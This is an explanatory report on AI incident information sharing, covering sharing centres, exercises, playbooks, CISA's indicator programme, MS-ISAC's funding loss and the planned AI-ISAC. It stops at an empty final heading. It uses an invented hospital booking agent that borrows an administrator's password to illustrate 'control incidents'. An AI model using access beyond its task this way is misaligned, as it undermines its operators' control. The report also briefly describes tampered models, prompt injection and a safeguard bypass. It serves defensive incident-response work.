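# Information sharing for AI incidents: sharing centres, tabletop exercises and playbooks

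## What counts as an AI incident, and what are the three instruments for?

An AI incident is an event in which someone attacks or misuses an AI system, or the system fails or acts outside its instructions, and harm follows or could have followed. Many organisations run the same systems, so what one learns from an incident can protect the others if they hear of it in time and know how to respond. Three instruments help with this. An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a membership organisation that collects, analyses and passes on information about threats, usually for one industry. Water, finance and healthcare each have one, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to an invented incident while an organiser gives them new facts. A playbook is a written procedure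 for who does what, and in what order, when an incident occurs.

An invented case shows how the three instruments differ. A hospital buys a model that sorts chest scans by urgency. A radiologist notices a scan of an obviously collapsed lung at the bottom of the queue, and the IT staff find that the model file on their server does not match the one the vendor built. Somebody altered it between the vendor and the hospital, so that any scan carrying a certain small mark is labelled "not urgent". Forty other hospitals run the same model.

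In the next hour the hospital needs its playbook. A good one names the person who may switch the model off at night, the colleague who keeps a copy of the altered file as evidence, and the doctors who re-read the scans the model has already sorted. The forty other hospitals need the sharing centre. The first hospital can send it the altered file's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. Analysts at the centre check the finding, remove the hospital's name and send the fingerprint to every member, so each can find out within minutes whether it has the same file. In an exercise months earlier, the staff could have spent an afternoon talking through such a night. They might have discovered that their playbook assigned the shutdown to a manager who never works nights, or that their contract with the vendor forbade them to warn anyone else.

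### Attacks on AI systems, and AI systems that overstep

The altered scan model is an AI security incident, meaning an AI incident that threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or anything connected to it. Confidentiality fails when someone reads data they should not, such as patient records or the model's parameters. Integrity fails when someone changes the system or its data without permission, as happened with the scan model. Availability fails when people who need the system cannot use it.

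US agencies began with incidents of this type. On 13 June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system, according to *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024) from WaterISAC, the water utilities' sharing centre. CISA held this exercise and a second one through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies and other governments. It wanted to collect information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents" and promised to include the lessons in a playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

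CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) does not cover fairness or ethics. If the scan model regularly ranked one group of patients as less urgent than their scans warranted, with no attacker involved, that would be an AI incident, and perhaps a worse one than the tampering, but it would fall outside the playbook's scope.

Nor does the idea of a security incident fit well when the trouble starts with the AI system itself. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary guidance on such cases, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, which are systems that carry out actions on their own in pursuit of a goal. The agencies' term is "SI control incident". (US officials have written "SI", for "super intelligence", since President Trump ordered agencies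 on 29 September 2026 to use it in place of "AI", a change of name that left the legal definition of the technology as it was, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).)

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. Only those that define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight count, whether explicit or implicit. A control incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not harm anyone outside the organisation.

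The key word is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. Suppose the hospital also runs an agent that books appointments. While working through a backlog, the agent finds an administrator's password in a shared folder and uses it to move other departments' bookings. Nobody asked it to do that, so this is a control incident, even if the new times suit every patient. Now suppose the agent did the same thing because a stranger had hidden an order in an incoming email, which is called prompt injection. The agencies count the resulting actions as instructed, and so do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. They take the same view of a model into which someone has deliberately built a backdoor. The hospital therefore has a security incident with the scan model, however strangely the model behaves, because a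 person put the behaviour there.

A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a technician spots the password in the shared folder and removes it before the agent uses it, the hospital has had a near miss. The hospital now knows that its agent could read a folder it should not have had access to, and any other hospital with the same booking agent would want to know that too.

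According to NIST, NSA and CISA, a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. One event can be both. If an agent breaks into another company's computers during a test, its operator has a control incident and the other company has a cybersecurity incident. But a control incident does not have to involve hacking. The agencies' examples include agents that operate physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contact outsiders without permission or carry out unauthorised financial transactions.

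The line between "source" and "target" is not entirely clean. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the agencies reproduce in a footnote, covers violations of security policies and acceptable-use policies as well as threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability. An agent that borrows an administrator's password has surely violated one of those policies. The definition also includes imminent threats of violation, so some events that would be near misses under the control definition are incidents under the older cybersecurity definition. Two organisations could therefore correctly classify the same event in different ways.

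The origin of an incident still matters because it determines which facts are worth sharing. After an attack, the useful facts include the fingerprint of the altered file, the addresses the attack came from and the method used. Other organisations can search for these and block them. After a control incident, there may be no attacker to block. Others need to know which permissions the agent had, what task it was working on, why the monitoring missed the incident and how staff stopped it. These facts are harder to put into a form that a computer can check automatically. They are also more awkward to share because they describe the operator's own mistakes.

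### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, tried to separate them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). It defines information sharing as the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. This exchange runs in several directions and happens whether or not there has been an incident. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority that a particular event has met set criteria. It runs one way, comes after the event and within a fixed time, and is usually based on a legal duty or an agreement, though organisations can also report voluntarily.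 Incident response means containing the incident, limiting the damage and recovering, often under time pressure and with incomplete information.

The hospital might do all three in one night. Its staff respond when they switch the model off, share when they send the file's fingerprint to the sharing centre, and report if they notify a health regulator. None of these replaces the others. Reporting to the regulator does not warn the forty hospitals, and the regulator may still require a report after they have been warned. Of the three instruments, a sharing centre is for sharing, and a playbook is mainly for response, although a good one also covers whom to tell. An exercise can rehearse any of these activities. Reporting has its own laws and thresholds, and the Forum, for one, stays out of compulsory reporting, as it told a NIST workshop in its slides of the same title.

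The Frontier Model Forum argues that confusing them does practical damage. The clearest case is a sharing arrangement that unintentionally triggers a reporting duty. If a message to the sharing centre started a legal deadline, the hospital's lawyers would reasonably want to hold it until they were sure of the facts, and meanwhile the altered model would go on sorting scans in forty other places. If a rule requires the root cause within a few days and nobody has found it yet, the authority will get either a guess or a report that took responders away from the incident. A duty to report also does not create an ability to respond, because a government office can receive a thousand reports and have nobody to send.

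The distinction matters most for near misses. The Forum would leave most of them to voluntary channels rather than formal reporting. It argues that a very broad reporting duty buries serious reports under trivial ones and discourages companies from mentioning early warning signs at all. It adds that what counts as an "incident" for reporting purposes depends on the regulatory context, the type of risk and the capabilities of the system.

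The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in narrow duties and voluntary channels. The brief also presents its warnings as lessons from comparable fields without working through any cases. The point about accidental reporting duties still seems sound, because it depends only on lawyers being cautious. The advice on near misses is less convincing, because voluntary channels spare companies a lot of paperwork but also let a company keep quiet about an embarrassing near miss, such as the password in the shared folder.

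### What the US government asked for in 2025

American AI policy includes all three instruments but doesn't give them equal weight. The main statement of that policy is the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025), which covers incidents in two separate passages motivated by different concerns.

One passage is about protecting critical infrastructure, such as power and water, from attackers who exploit weaknesses in AI systems. In it, the White House called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, would lead it, together with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced models. The centre would promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors.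 Seven months later, officials were still discussing it with industry, Nextgov reported. The hospital's altered file fits the centre's purpose, but the booking agent with the borrowed password fits it badly, since no one was threatening anything. In the same passage, the White House also called for DHS to issue guidance to companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats, and for federal agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector, through existing channels where possible.

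The other passage starts from the possibility that AI systems fail, and its aim is to keep the effects on critical services small. It contains three recommendations:

- NIST, including CAISI, should work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to bring AI into the standards, response frameworks and best practices of incident response teams, and into their technical equipment, such as the "fly-away kits" that a team carries to the site of an incident.
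- The government should modify CISA's Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks to take account of AI systems. The new versions should require an agency's chief information security officer to consult its chief AI officer, its senior privacy official, CAISI and others as appropriate, and agencies should then update their own playbooks to match.
- The Department of Defense, DHS and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence should encourage the responsible sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities, as part of work already under way on an earlier cybersecurity order.

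The consultation requirement is the most concrete of these recommendations. A security officer facing a misbehaving model may know a lot about networks but very little about models, and the rule would bring in people who understand models. None of the recommendations has a deadline or a budget, and none mentions exercises.

That omission drew criticism at once. Peirce and Gertz (2025) and their colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published passage-by-passage comments on the plan, and Peirce judged the incident-response actions "welcome but insufficient". She argued that cybersecurity partnerships between government and companies have mostly exchanged information and done little joint planning or training before an incident. She wanted government and industry to write joint playbooks and hold regular exercises with AI-specific scenarios, so that federal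 teams and company staff could work together from the first hour of an incident. CISA had already run its two exercises and published a playbook for collaboration with companies, so her complaint is best read as a call to make such work routine.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked areas of AI security work using an expert workshop and interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society, with more than 20 contributors in all. Information and incident sharing came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, but sixth in cost-effectiveness. Incident response frameworks and playbooks came third in cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten most important areas. Exercises were not listed separately among those ten either. The panel was small, and some of the authors work for firms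 that sell AI security services, although the recommendations they flag as good for their own business are mostly for other work, such as red-teaming and auditing. Taken at face value, the rankings suggest that a playbook is cheap and useful to write, while a working sharing system is more valuable but gives less benefit for the money.

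## How does an information sharing and analysis centre work, and does sharing help?

### How the centres began and who pays for them

ISACs go back to the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), which President Clinton signed on 22 May. He wanted to protect critical infrastructure such as banking, power and telecommunications from attack, preferably without new regulation. Private companies owned many of these systems, and Clinton told officials to "strongly encourage" them to create their own sharing and analysis centre. The companies would decide how it worked. It would gather reports of vulnerabilities and intrusions, remove sensitive details, analyse the rest and pass the results to industry and to a new warning centre at the FBI.

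Clinton suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, as a model. The ISAC would have technical experts but no regulatory or police role. It would keep statistics on what was normal in each industry, along with a library of past cases. Its lack of powers was probably an advantage, since a company has less to fear from reporting problems to a body that cannot fine or prosecute it.

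The directive described a single centre, but industries set up separate ones. In early 2000 an existing coordination body for telephone networks became the telecommunications ISAC, according to NSTAC, a committee that advises the president on telecommunications. By January 2001 there were four ISACs, and 19 technology companies had just founded the newest, the IT-ISAC, according to Nextgov's *IT firms join to share security information* (2001). The IT-ISAC says it now has more than 100 members.

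The centres differ widely in whom they serve and how they are funded. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, runs the Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) for state and local governments. A single town can join, or a state can buy a membership that covers every level of government within its borders. Governments with annual operating budgets below $25 million form the lowest tier, and some of them pay a reduced fee or nothing. WaterISAC reaches 20,000 of the smallest water utilities through a partnership with the National Rural Water Association (Starks, 2026, *WaterISAC reckons with range of threats after summer of cyberattacks*). It has also chosen a software platform that several other ISACs already use, partly so that warnings can pass between industries.

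The government supports the centres but does not run them. DHS recognises particular ISACs as the designated forum for their sector, and it grants security clearances so that people in companies can see classified threat information. It had 1,991 such clearances active in 2024. An ISAC cannot require its members to report.

### From one hospital's report to forty hospitals' searches

In the invented example of the hospital with the altered scan model, the security officer logs in to the centre's portal and submits the altered file's fingerprint, the model's name and version, the server it came from and a note on how the radiologist noticed the problem. She also states how widely the centre may share the information and whether it may name the hospital. CISA has a similar rule for Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), its national programme for exchanging threat data. It needs a private contributor's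 consent before it tells other federal agencies who the contributor is, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Homeland Security inspector general (DHS OIG).

Next, the centre's staff remove whatever identifies the hospital or its patients, such as staff names, network addresses and any patient data in the sample scans. In AIS, software searches each submission for personal information and sends anything doubtful to a human reviewer. Removing too much also does harm, because analysts need context around a technical clue to work out who is behind an attack (*Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence*, 2017). For example, the hospital's warning is nearly useless without the name of the scan model's vendor, but if it includes both that name and the installation date, someone who knows the vendor's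 customers could guess which hospital it was.

The analysts then check whether the report is right. A file can have an unfamiliar fingerprint because somebody tampered with it or because the vendor recently updated it, so the analysts ask the vendor for the official fingerprint. They also run the file on test scans with and without the suspicious mark, and search past reports for anything similar. If they make a mistake, forty hospitals might switch off a tool that works.

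Analysts can also see patterns that no single member could. WaterISAC's director told Starks that attackers had mainly got into water systems through programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves. Many of these controllers date from before hacking was a common concern. Each utility knows only how its own intruder got in, so it takes many cases to show that the same kind of device is the weak point across the industry.

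If the report holds up, the centre sends out an alert. MS-ISAC does the same when one member encounters a new threat, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). MS-ISAC's senior vice president, Carlos Kizzee, described helping a member with something "novel but trending" and wanting to alert everyone at once. The alert about the scan model would include text for people to read and a data file for their security software.

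At the other hospitals, the software compares the fingerprint with the files on their servers. A hospital that finds a match follows its playbook and ideally tells the centre, so that the analysts learn how far the altered file has spread. A hospital that finds no match may still have a different version of the altered file. Changing a single character gives a file a completely different fingerprint, so an attacker could get a second version past the search. The written explanation matters partly because a radiologist who knows about the mark can look for the behaviour whatever the file's fingerprint.

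Some reports start with data that is collected automatically. MS-ISAC collects data from roughly 400,000 devices running its security software and from nearly 1,100 sensors that watch network traffic for intrusions, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026).

### How far a warning may travel, and in what format

The security officer's instruction about who may see her report usually takes the form of a colour. The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of labels that the sender attaches to a message, and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains it. The current version has four colours:

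- **Red**: only the individual people who receive the message may know its contents.
- **Amber**: recipients may tell colleagues and clients who need to know. A stricter variant, "amber+strict", excludes clients.
- **Green**: recipients may pass it around their wider community, but not over public channels.
- **Clear**: anyone may have it.

If the hospital marked its report red and read it out on a call, the listeners could not ask their own IT staff to search for the file. Amber would allow that search, and green would also let a member warn a hospital outside the ISAC. A cautious lawyer will tend to choose a more restrictive colour, which protects fewer patients.

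The labels rely on trust, because a marking cannot stop anyone from forwarding a message. According to DHS OIG, CISA marks what it distributes and expects federal recipients to honour the marking.

Many organisations use a standard called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) for the data file. A STIX entry for the altered model would contain a pattern to search for (here, a file with a given fingerprint), the date from which the pattern is valid, and the colour that limits how widely the entry may be shared. It could also include the analysts' level of confidence. A companion standard, TAXII, governs how computers request and receive these entries. Together, the two standards allow a warning to go from the centre to a member's security software without anyone retyping it.

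Recipients often cannot load the indicators they receive into their own tools. CISA officials told the inspector general that some federal agencies have this problem because security vendors support the latest versions of the two standards unevenly. Facts about a control incident are hard to put into these formats at all, so they still have to reach a person who will read them.

### What the evidence measures

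AIS has the longest public record of any sharing programme in the United States, because the 2015 information-sharing law required inspectors general to examine such sharing every two years. CISA created the service in 2016. It is free and voluntary, and its participants include federal agencies, companies, state governments and ISACs. They exchange "indicators", meaning clues to an attack such as a file's fingerprint or a hostile network address, and "defensive measures" that block or detect one. DHS OIG gives these yearly figures:

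| Year | Participants | Indicators and measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

Two contributors account for most of the fall and later rise in the volume of items shared. Volume fell in 2022 when a federal partner that had supplied about 9 million items stopped taking part. It rose in 2024 because one private cybersecurity platform, which had joined in March, supplied 89 per cent of the items open to all participants and 83 per cent of those in a separate federal collection.

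Even the 10.3 million figure almost certainly includes the same material twice. CISA added the collections together, and the platform's share works out at about 4.4 million items in each of the two. Without that contributor, the 2024 total would be roughly 1.5 million, which is still a modest improvement on 2023.

The audit contains much less evidence on whether the service is useful. The inspector general's staff asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, all of them private companies. Those ten found the service useful and effective, but their answers are weak evidence because those who replied are likely to be the ones who use the service. The auditors also checked 34 unclassified items and judged that CISA had shared them promptly and adequately. Neither the survey nor this check could show whether a recipient had stopped an attack.

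An earlier audit covering 2019 and 2020 found that the shared information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", even though participation and volume were at their highest in that period (quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*). Two years before that audit, DHS OIG (2020) had already recommended that CISA improve the information's quality by getting participants to share more, finishing system upgrades and hiring staff for training and outreach.

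CISA seems to have reached a similar view. Its early priority was speed, but when it announced an overhaul of the programme it wrote that practitioners now "value context, precision, and tailored insights over volume and velocity alone". In a technical upgrade in March 2022, it began attaching a score to each item so that recipients could filter out the doubtful ones. Agencies and companies told CISA that they could cope with the volume but struggled to pick out what mattered to their own sector. That is a fairly good argument for ISACs, because an analyst who works only for hospitals can discard a warning about pipeline controllers before it reaches anyone.

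Running AIS costs about $1 million a month, or about $114,000 per participant in 2024. The cost per organisation reached is lower, because a participating ISAC can pass the material on to its members. How much lower depends on how widely ISACs share it.

Academic research gives a reason to expect pooling to help. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) describes a study that compared what two leading commercial providers knew about the same 22 groups of attackers and found that their indicators barely overlapped. Each provider was missing most of what the other had, so a defender who combines their data should see more. Research on the COVID-19 period found that combining commercial feeds did improve coverage of threats, according to *Who Shares What?* (2024).

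But more coverage brings more false alarms. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* cites an estimate that defenders use 7.7 providers on average. So many indicators can leave a security team too busy to act on the ones that point to real threats.

These studies measured how many threats appear in a feed, not how many break-ins the feed prevents. Comparing the losses of ISAC members with those of non-members would test prevention more directly, but it would be hard to do well. Organisations that join are probably larger and better defended to begin with, which would make the ISAC look more effective than it is, and a blocked attack may leave no trace to count. On present evidence, pooling probably lets defenders see more threats, but how much damage it prevents is unknown, and the number of indicators exchanged is a poor guide to it.

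### MS-ISAC after the federal money

A large change in MS-ISAC's funding has since provided evidence about what members will pay for. New York State launched and funded the centre in 2003, and around ten states soon took part, Kizzee told Inside Cybersecurity. Federal support followed within about two years, and membership then stayed free for two decades.

In March 2025 CISA cut $10 million from MS-ISAC's budget, about half the total. The remaining federal money ended that September, when CISA's agreement with the Center for Internet Security expired. The Center kept the services running for about $1 million a month and began to charge for membership. MS-ISAC had 18,574 members on the day the federal money ended. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it had 5,618 by mid-June 2026, a fall of about 70 per cent.

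Members left for different reasons. Washington State withdrew because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies lost what a state official called "a shared operating picture". Kentucky reviewed its security programmes and decided that membership was not worth the money. Many towns could not afford a new fee, and some states had already passed their budgets for the year.

Not all of the 18,574 members in the old total were active. Thousands had neither cancelled nor paid by June 2026, and the Center started removing them, along with members that used few of its services. Membership had been free, so some of them had presumably never used it much. We therefore can't conclude that 70 per cent of members thought the service worthless.

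In *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, the Center judged the effect on its threat intelligence "minimal overall and in some aspects actually positive". The Center sells the memberships, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it may be right. A centre can learn about a new attack from a few hundred well-placed sensors, and the Center's sensors and security software, which supply much of its raw data, had declined only slightly.

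The towns that left are worse off either way, because the alert no longer reaches them. CISA's spokeswoman told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency gives state and local governments timely intelligence and free tools. But CISA has shrunk considerably, and some local officials doubt how far they can rely on it.

Some federal money may return. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed a law to restore the funding, according to GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026). That month, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) clarified that towns and states could spend federal cybersecurity grants on individual services from the Center but not on membership, because it could not tell what each service in the bundle cost, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Grant Funding* (2026). The Center has since announced, in *Federal Cybersecurity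 Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, that the grants can also pay for membership. By autumn, 16 states were paying for memberships that cover all their local governments, up from 15 in June.

MS-ISAC's history shows a funding problem for anyone planning a new centre, including the proposed AI-ISAC. Free membership brings in small organisations, which are the least able to protect themselves, but it makes the whole network depend on one sponsor. Charging a fee avoids that dependence but excludes many of the organisations that most need the warnings.

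### Why a member might stay silent

Members that pay the fee don't have to contribute information. Economists call enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it free-riding. Threat information is especially open to this because the member that reports an incident spends staff time, needs legal advice and risks embarrassment, while everybody else gets the benefit.

*Beyond Free Riding* (2017) describes members of sharing communities who take in warnings and contribute little. The paper proposes judging contributions by quality rather than number, because a member can hide this by sending in thousands of worthless indicators. Quality includes whether a contribution is correct, relevant and useful, and whether anyone else had already supplied it.

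Organisations sometimes have innocent reasons for not sharing. Certain federal agencies told CISA that they lacked the skill to produce indicators useful to others. Some were reluctant to spend resources preparing their findings for outsiders, which is closer to free-riding. *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* notes that other organisations hold back because they think sharing is risky. Legal protection can reduce that risk.

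In theory, competing companies can have reason to share security information. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, by Gal-Or and Ghose, models competing firms that choose how much to spend on security and how much to share. In the model, doing more of either makes it worthwhile to do more of the other. Sharing is also more valuable in industries where customers can easily switch between products, and more valuable to larger firms. The result about firm size fits the experience of small towns and utilities fairly well, since they tend to need help before they can join in.

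An invented example shows how a sharing arrangement can last even when every member is selfish. Suppose an ISAC has 21 members, each of which has one incident a year. Reporting an incident leaves a member 50 worse off and each of the 20 others 10 better off. The others gain 200 in total, so the group is 150 better off. But a member that thought only about this one incident would not report it.

Now suppose that members expect to deal with each other for years and that the centre expels for good anyone it catches withholding. If everybody reports, each member gains 200 a year from the others' reports and spends 50 on its own, for a net gain of 150. Members care somewhat less about the future, so next year's value counts for 0.9 of this year's. The whole stream is then worth

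150 + 0.9 × 150 + 0.9² × 150 + … = 150 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,500.

A member that withholds saves 50 now. If the others find out, it loses the membership from next year onwards, which is worth 0.9 × 1,500 = 1,350 today. Let *p* be the chance that they find out. Reporting is the better choice when *p* × 1,350 is at least 50, which means that

*p* ≥ 50 / 1,350 ≈ 0.037.

So the arrangement holds as long as the other members notice withholding at least about 4 per cent of the time. The threshold is the same for a member that plans to withhold every year.

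The result depends heavily on the cost of reporting. If each report cost 150 instead of 50, the group would still gain 50 from it, but membership would be worth only 500, and other members would have to notice withholding a third of the time. This is why embarrassing incidents are the hardest to get members to share, even when sharing would leave the group better off.

Even a 4 per cent chance of discovery may be hard to reach, because peers rarely know who has had an incident. Withholding is discovered only if someone outside the organisation learns of the incident, perhaps because the attacker boasts about it, a customer complains or the centre's own sensors detect the intrusion. The hospital with the altered scan model could restore the vendor's original file, say nothing and keep receiving everyone else's warnings. The incident with its booking agent would be even easier to hide, because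 there is no attacker who might talk and an agent using a valid password may look like an ordinary administrator to a network sensor.

The threat of expulsion is also doubtful, because a centre funded by members' fees loses income whenever it expels a member and can no longer warn that organisation. If the chance of discovery is close to zero, or members don't believe they would be punished, each member has only the current incident to consider, and the selfish choice is to say nothing.

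## What has become of the planned AI-ISAC?

As of early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the White House called for the AI-ISAC, there was no public sign that it had opened. The latest official account of it was ten months old. Several other channels exist or are planned, and each covers part of the AI-ISAC's intended role. In October a White House task force also began designing a way for AI developers to notify the government when something goes wrong.

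### A sharing centre for a technology

DHS was to lead the AI-ISAC for all critical infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out in February 2026 that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. The outlet expected it to help AI companies share information about threats and brief the government on what they found. Federal agencies could then warn businesses about clever phishing messages, autonomous malware and weaknesses in AI models.

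The case for organising by technology is that many industries can use the same model. Suppose the vendor of the hospital's scan model had built it on a free image model from the internet, and somebody had tampered with that image model. A company that screens luggage and another that inspects pipeline welds might use the same image model. The healthcare ISAC could alert every member hospital and still miss both companies, because neither is in healthcare. A centre for AI could alert the hospitals and both companies.

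The same breadth makes it hard to say who the members should be. WaterISAC knows roughly who runs water systems, but almost every organisation now uses AI. The AI-ISAC could be a small group of developers who understand how models fail, or a very large warning service for the people who use them. A developer wants the details of an attack so that it can retrain a model, whereas a hospital mostly wants to know whether to switch something off immediately. The White House's reference to critical infrastructure sectors suggests a service for users, but Cybersecurity Dive mostly describes a group for developers.

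Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, gave the last official account at an industry conference on 3 February 2026. He called the plan "a pre-decisional memo" that was still moving through government, Nextgov reported. It contained "a couple of different options", and he knew of no timetable. He cared most about the balance between government and industry leadership, so it was still undecided who would be in charge. A month later, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) still described the planned centre as government-led.

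Andersen didn't want to build something too similar to what companies already had. He also wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group" later, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

In July, the newest story on CyberScoop's page about the AI-ISAC was still its report of Andersen's remarks. Officials may be working on the memo or may have let it lapse, but no public information shows which. Funding is one plausible obstacle, because CISA had ended its support for MS-ISAC only four months before Andersen spoke, which made it an awkward time for the agency to pay for a new centre.

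### Channels among companies

Two private arrangements predate the AI Action Plan. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities in their most advanced models. The information stays mainly among the six members, which makes frank discussion easier. If one company finds that a way of phrasing requests gets dangerous chemistry information out of its model, it can tell the other five to test theirs, whereas a warning to thousands of organisations would also teach the technique to many strangers. The hospital would not receive this information directly, and would benefit only if its vendor's model came from one of the six companies and that company fixed the problem.

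MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024 with more than 15 companies. An organisation submits a report about an AI system in real use, and MITRE removes the identifying details and shares the result with a community of approved members. MITRE considers organisations that submit reports for membership, which mildly discourages free-riding. The initiative grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, so it would suit the case of the altered scan model very well. It would probably suit the case of the booking agent that borrowed a password less well, because no attacker was involved.

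A much larger group of companies has proposed an exchange that would take both. Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that members of NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, more than 120 technology organisations, announced plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, explained that companies tend to investigate AI security incidents internally and keep what they learn to themselves, and that no widely used framework exists for sharing operational failures in confidence.

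Under the draft, an organisation would report an incident or near miss confidentially, and anyone affected would get prompt notice. To learn from the event, without blame or enforcement, analysts would then review everything around the failure, including the model, its safeguards, the tools it could use, the monitoring and the people in charge. SAFE might publish the results as tests that others can rerun, detection rules, recommended settings and advice on incident response. No single vendor could control the findings.

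Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that the usual channels for software flaws do not suit AI agents, because when a model uses access it should not have had, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. Krell's firm has some commercial interest in the subject, but his point holds for the booking agent, whose software worked as designed and whose password was valid. Another hospital could learn from a description of what the agent was trying to do and which folder it could read.

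SAFE's backers announced it as a proposal and openly invited others to help write the rules. Under the draft, confidential reporting can conflict with prompt notice to victims. If a company's agent has broken into another firm's server, for example, the victim will want to know whose agent it was. The plan also relies on members to volunteer their near misses, which are the events a selfish member can most easily hide.

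Six months after Andersen described the risk of a parallel group, one more or less existed in outline. The Linux Foundation's complaint was that nobody had a good way to share AI failures. An AI-ISAC confined to threats would not have addressed that complaint, so the government's delay should not be blamed for the parallel group.

### What the government has added

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a narrower working group. He told the Treasury, the National Cyber Director's office, the Department of Defense and the NSA to set up a collaboration between AI developers and providers of essential services such as banks, hospitals and energy networks. The White House announced the group in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Its members include developers of open-source models, but the National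 Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, did not name the companies.

The group shares vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems have found in ordinary software. Suppose three developers' models each find the same flaw in the software that controls a hospital's drug pumps. The pumps' small manufacturer would get three separate reports, while no one may be checking the ventilator software. By coordinating, the developers can divide the work and agree on which flaw to fix first. A summary from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) similarly describes the order's purpose as ranking repairs and coordinating the release of patches. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, CISA's tasks under the order included issuing directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems.

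The July group is therefore a real channel, but it covers only flaws that AI models find in other parties' software. That scope does not include an altered model file or an agent that exceeds its instructions.

Other proposals stem from concern that people will use AI models to cause large-scale harm. In July, Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, called for an AI threat fusion centre, where government and outside organisations would combine their partial information. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argued that channels for cyber threats will not be enough once models can give serious help to someone developing a biological weapon. Cyberattacks are common, and defenders have practice in sharing unclassified clues about them. Biological cases are rare, no settled channel between government and industry exists for them, and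 the government's knowledge of who is seeking such weapons is highly classified. A developer may therefore see suspicious requests without knowing that they match a weapons programme already known to an intelligence agency, while the agency never sees the requests.

Hersman's example of what happens without a channel is the dispute over Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable 5. On 12 June 2026 the government forced the company to take both offline. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying a narrow way around the safeguards had triggered it, and restored access on 30 June after an agreement. Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they played. Shared facts would have helped, but the two sides could still have disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. Hersman lists similar ideas from three research organisations, including the Institute for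 AI Policy and Strategy's "federal fusion point for AI risk information". All of these were proposals when she wrote.

### The Super Intelligence Force

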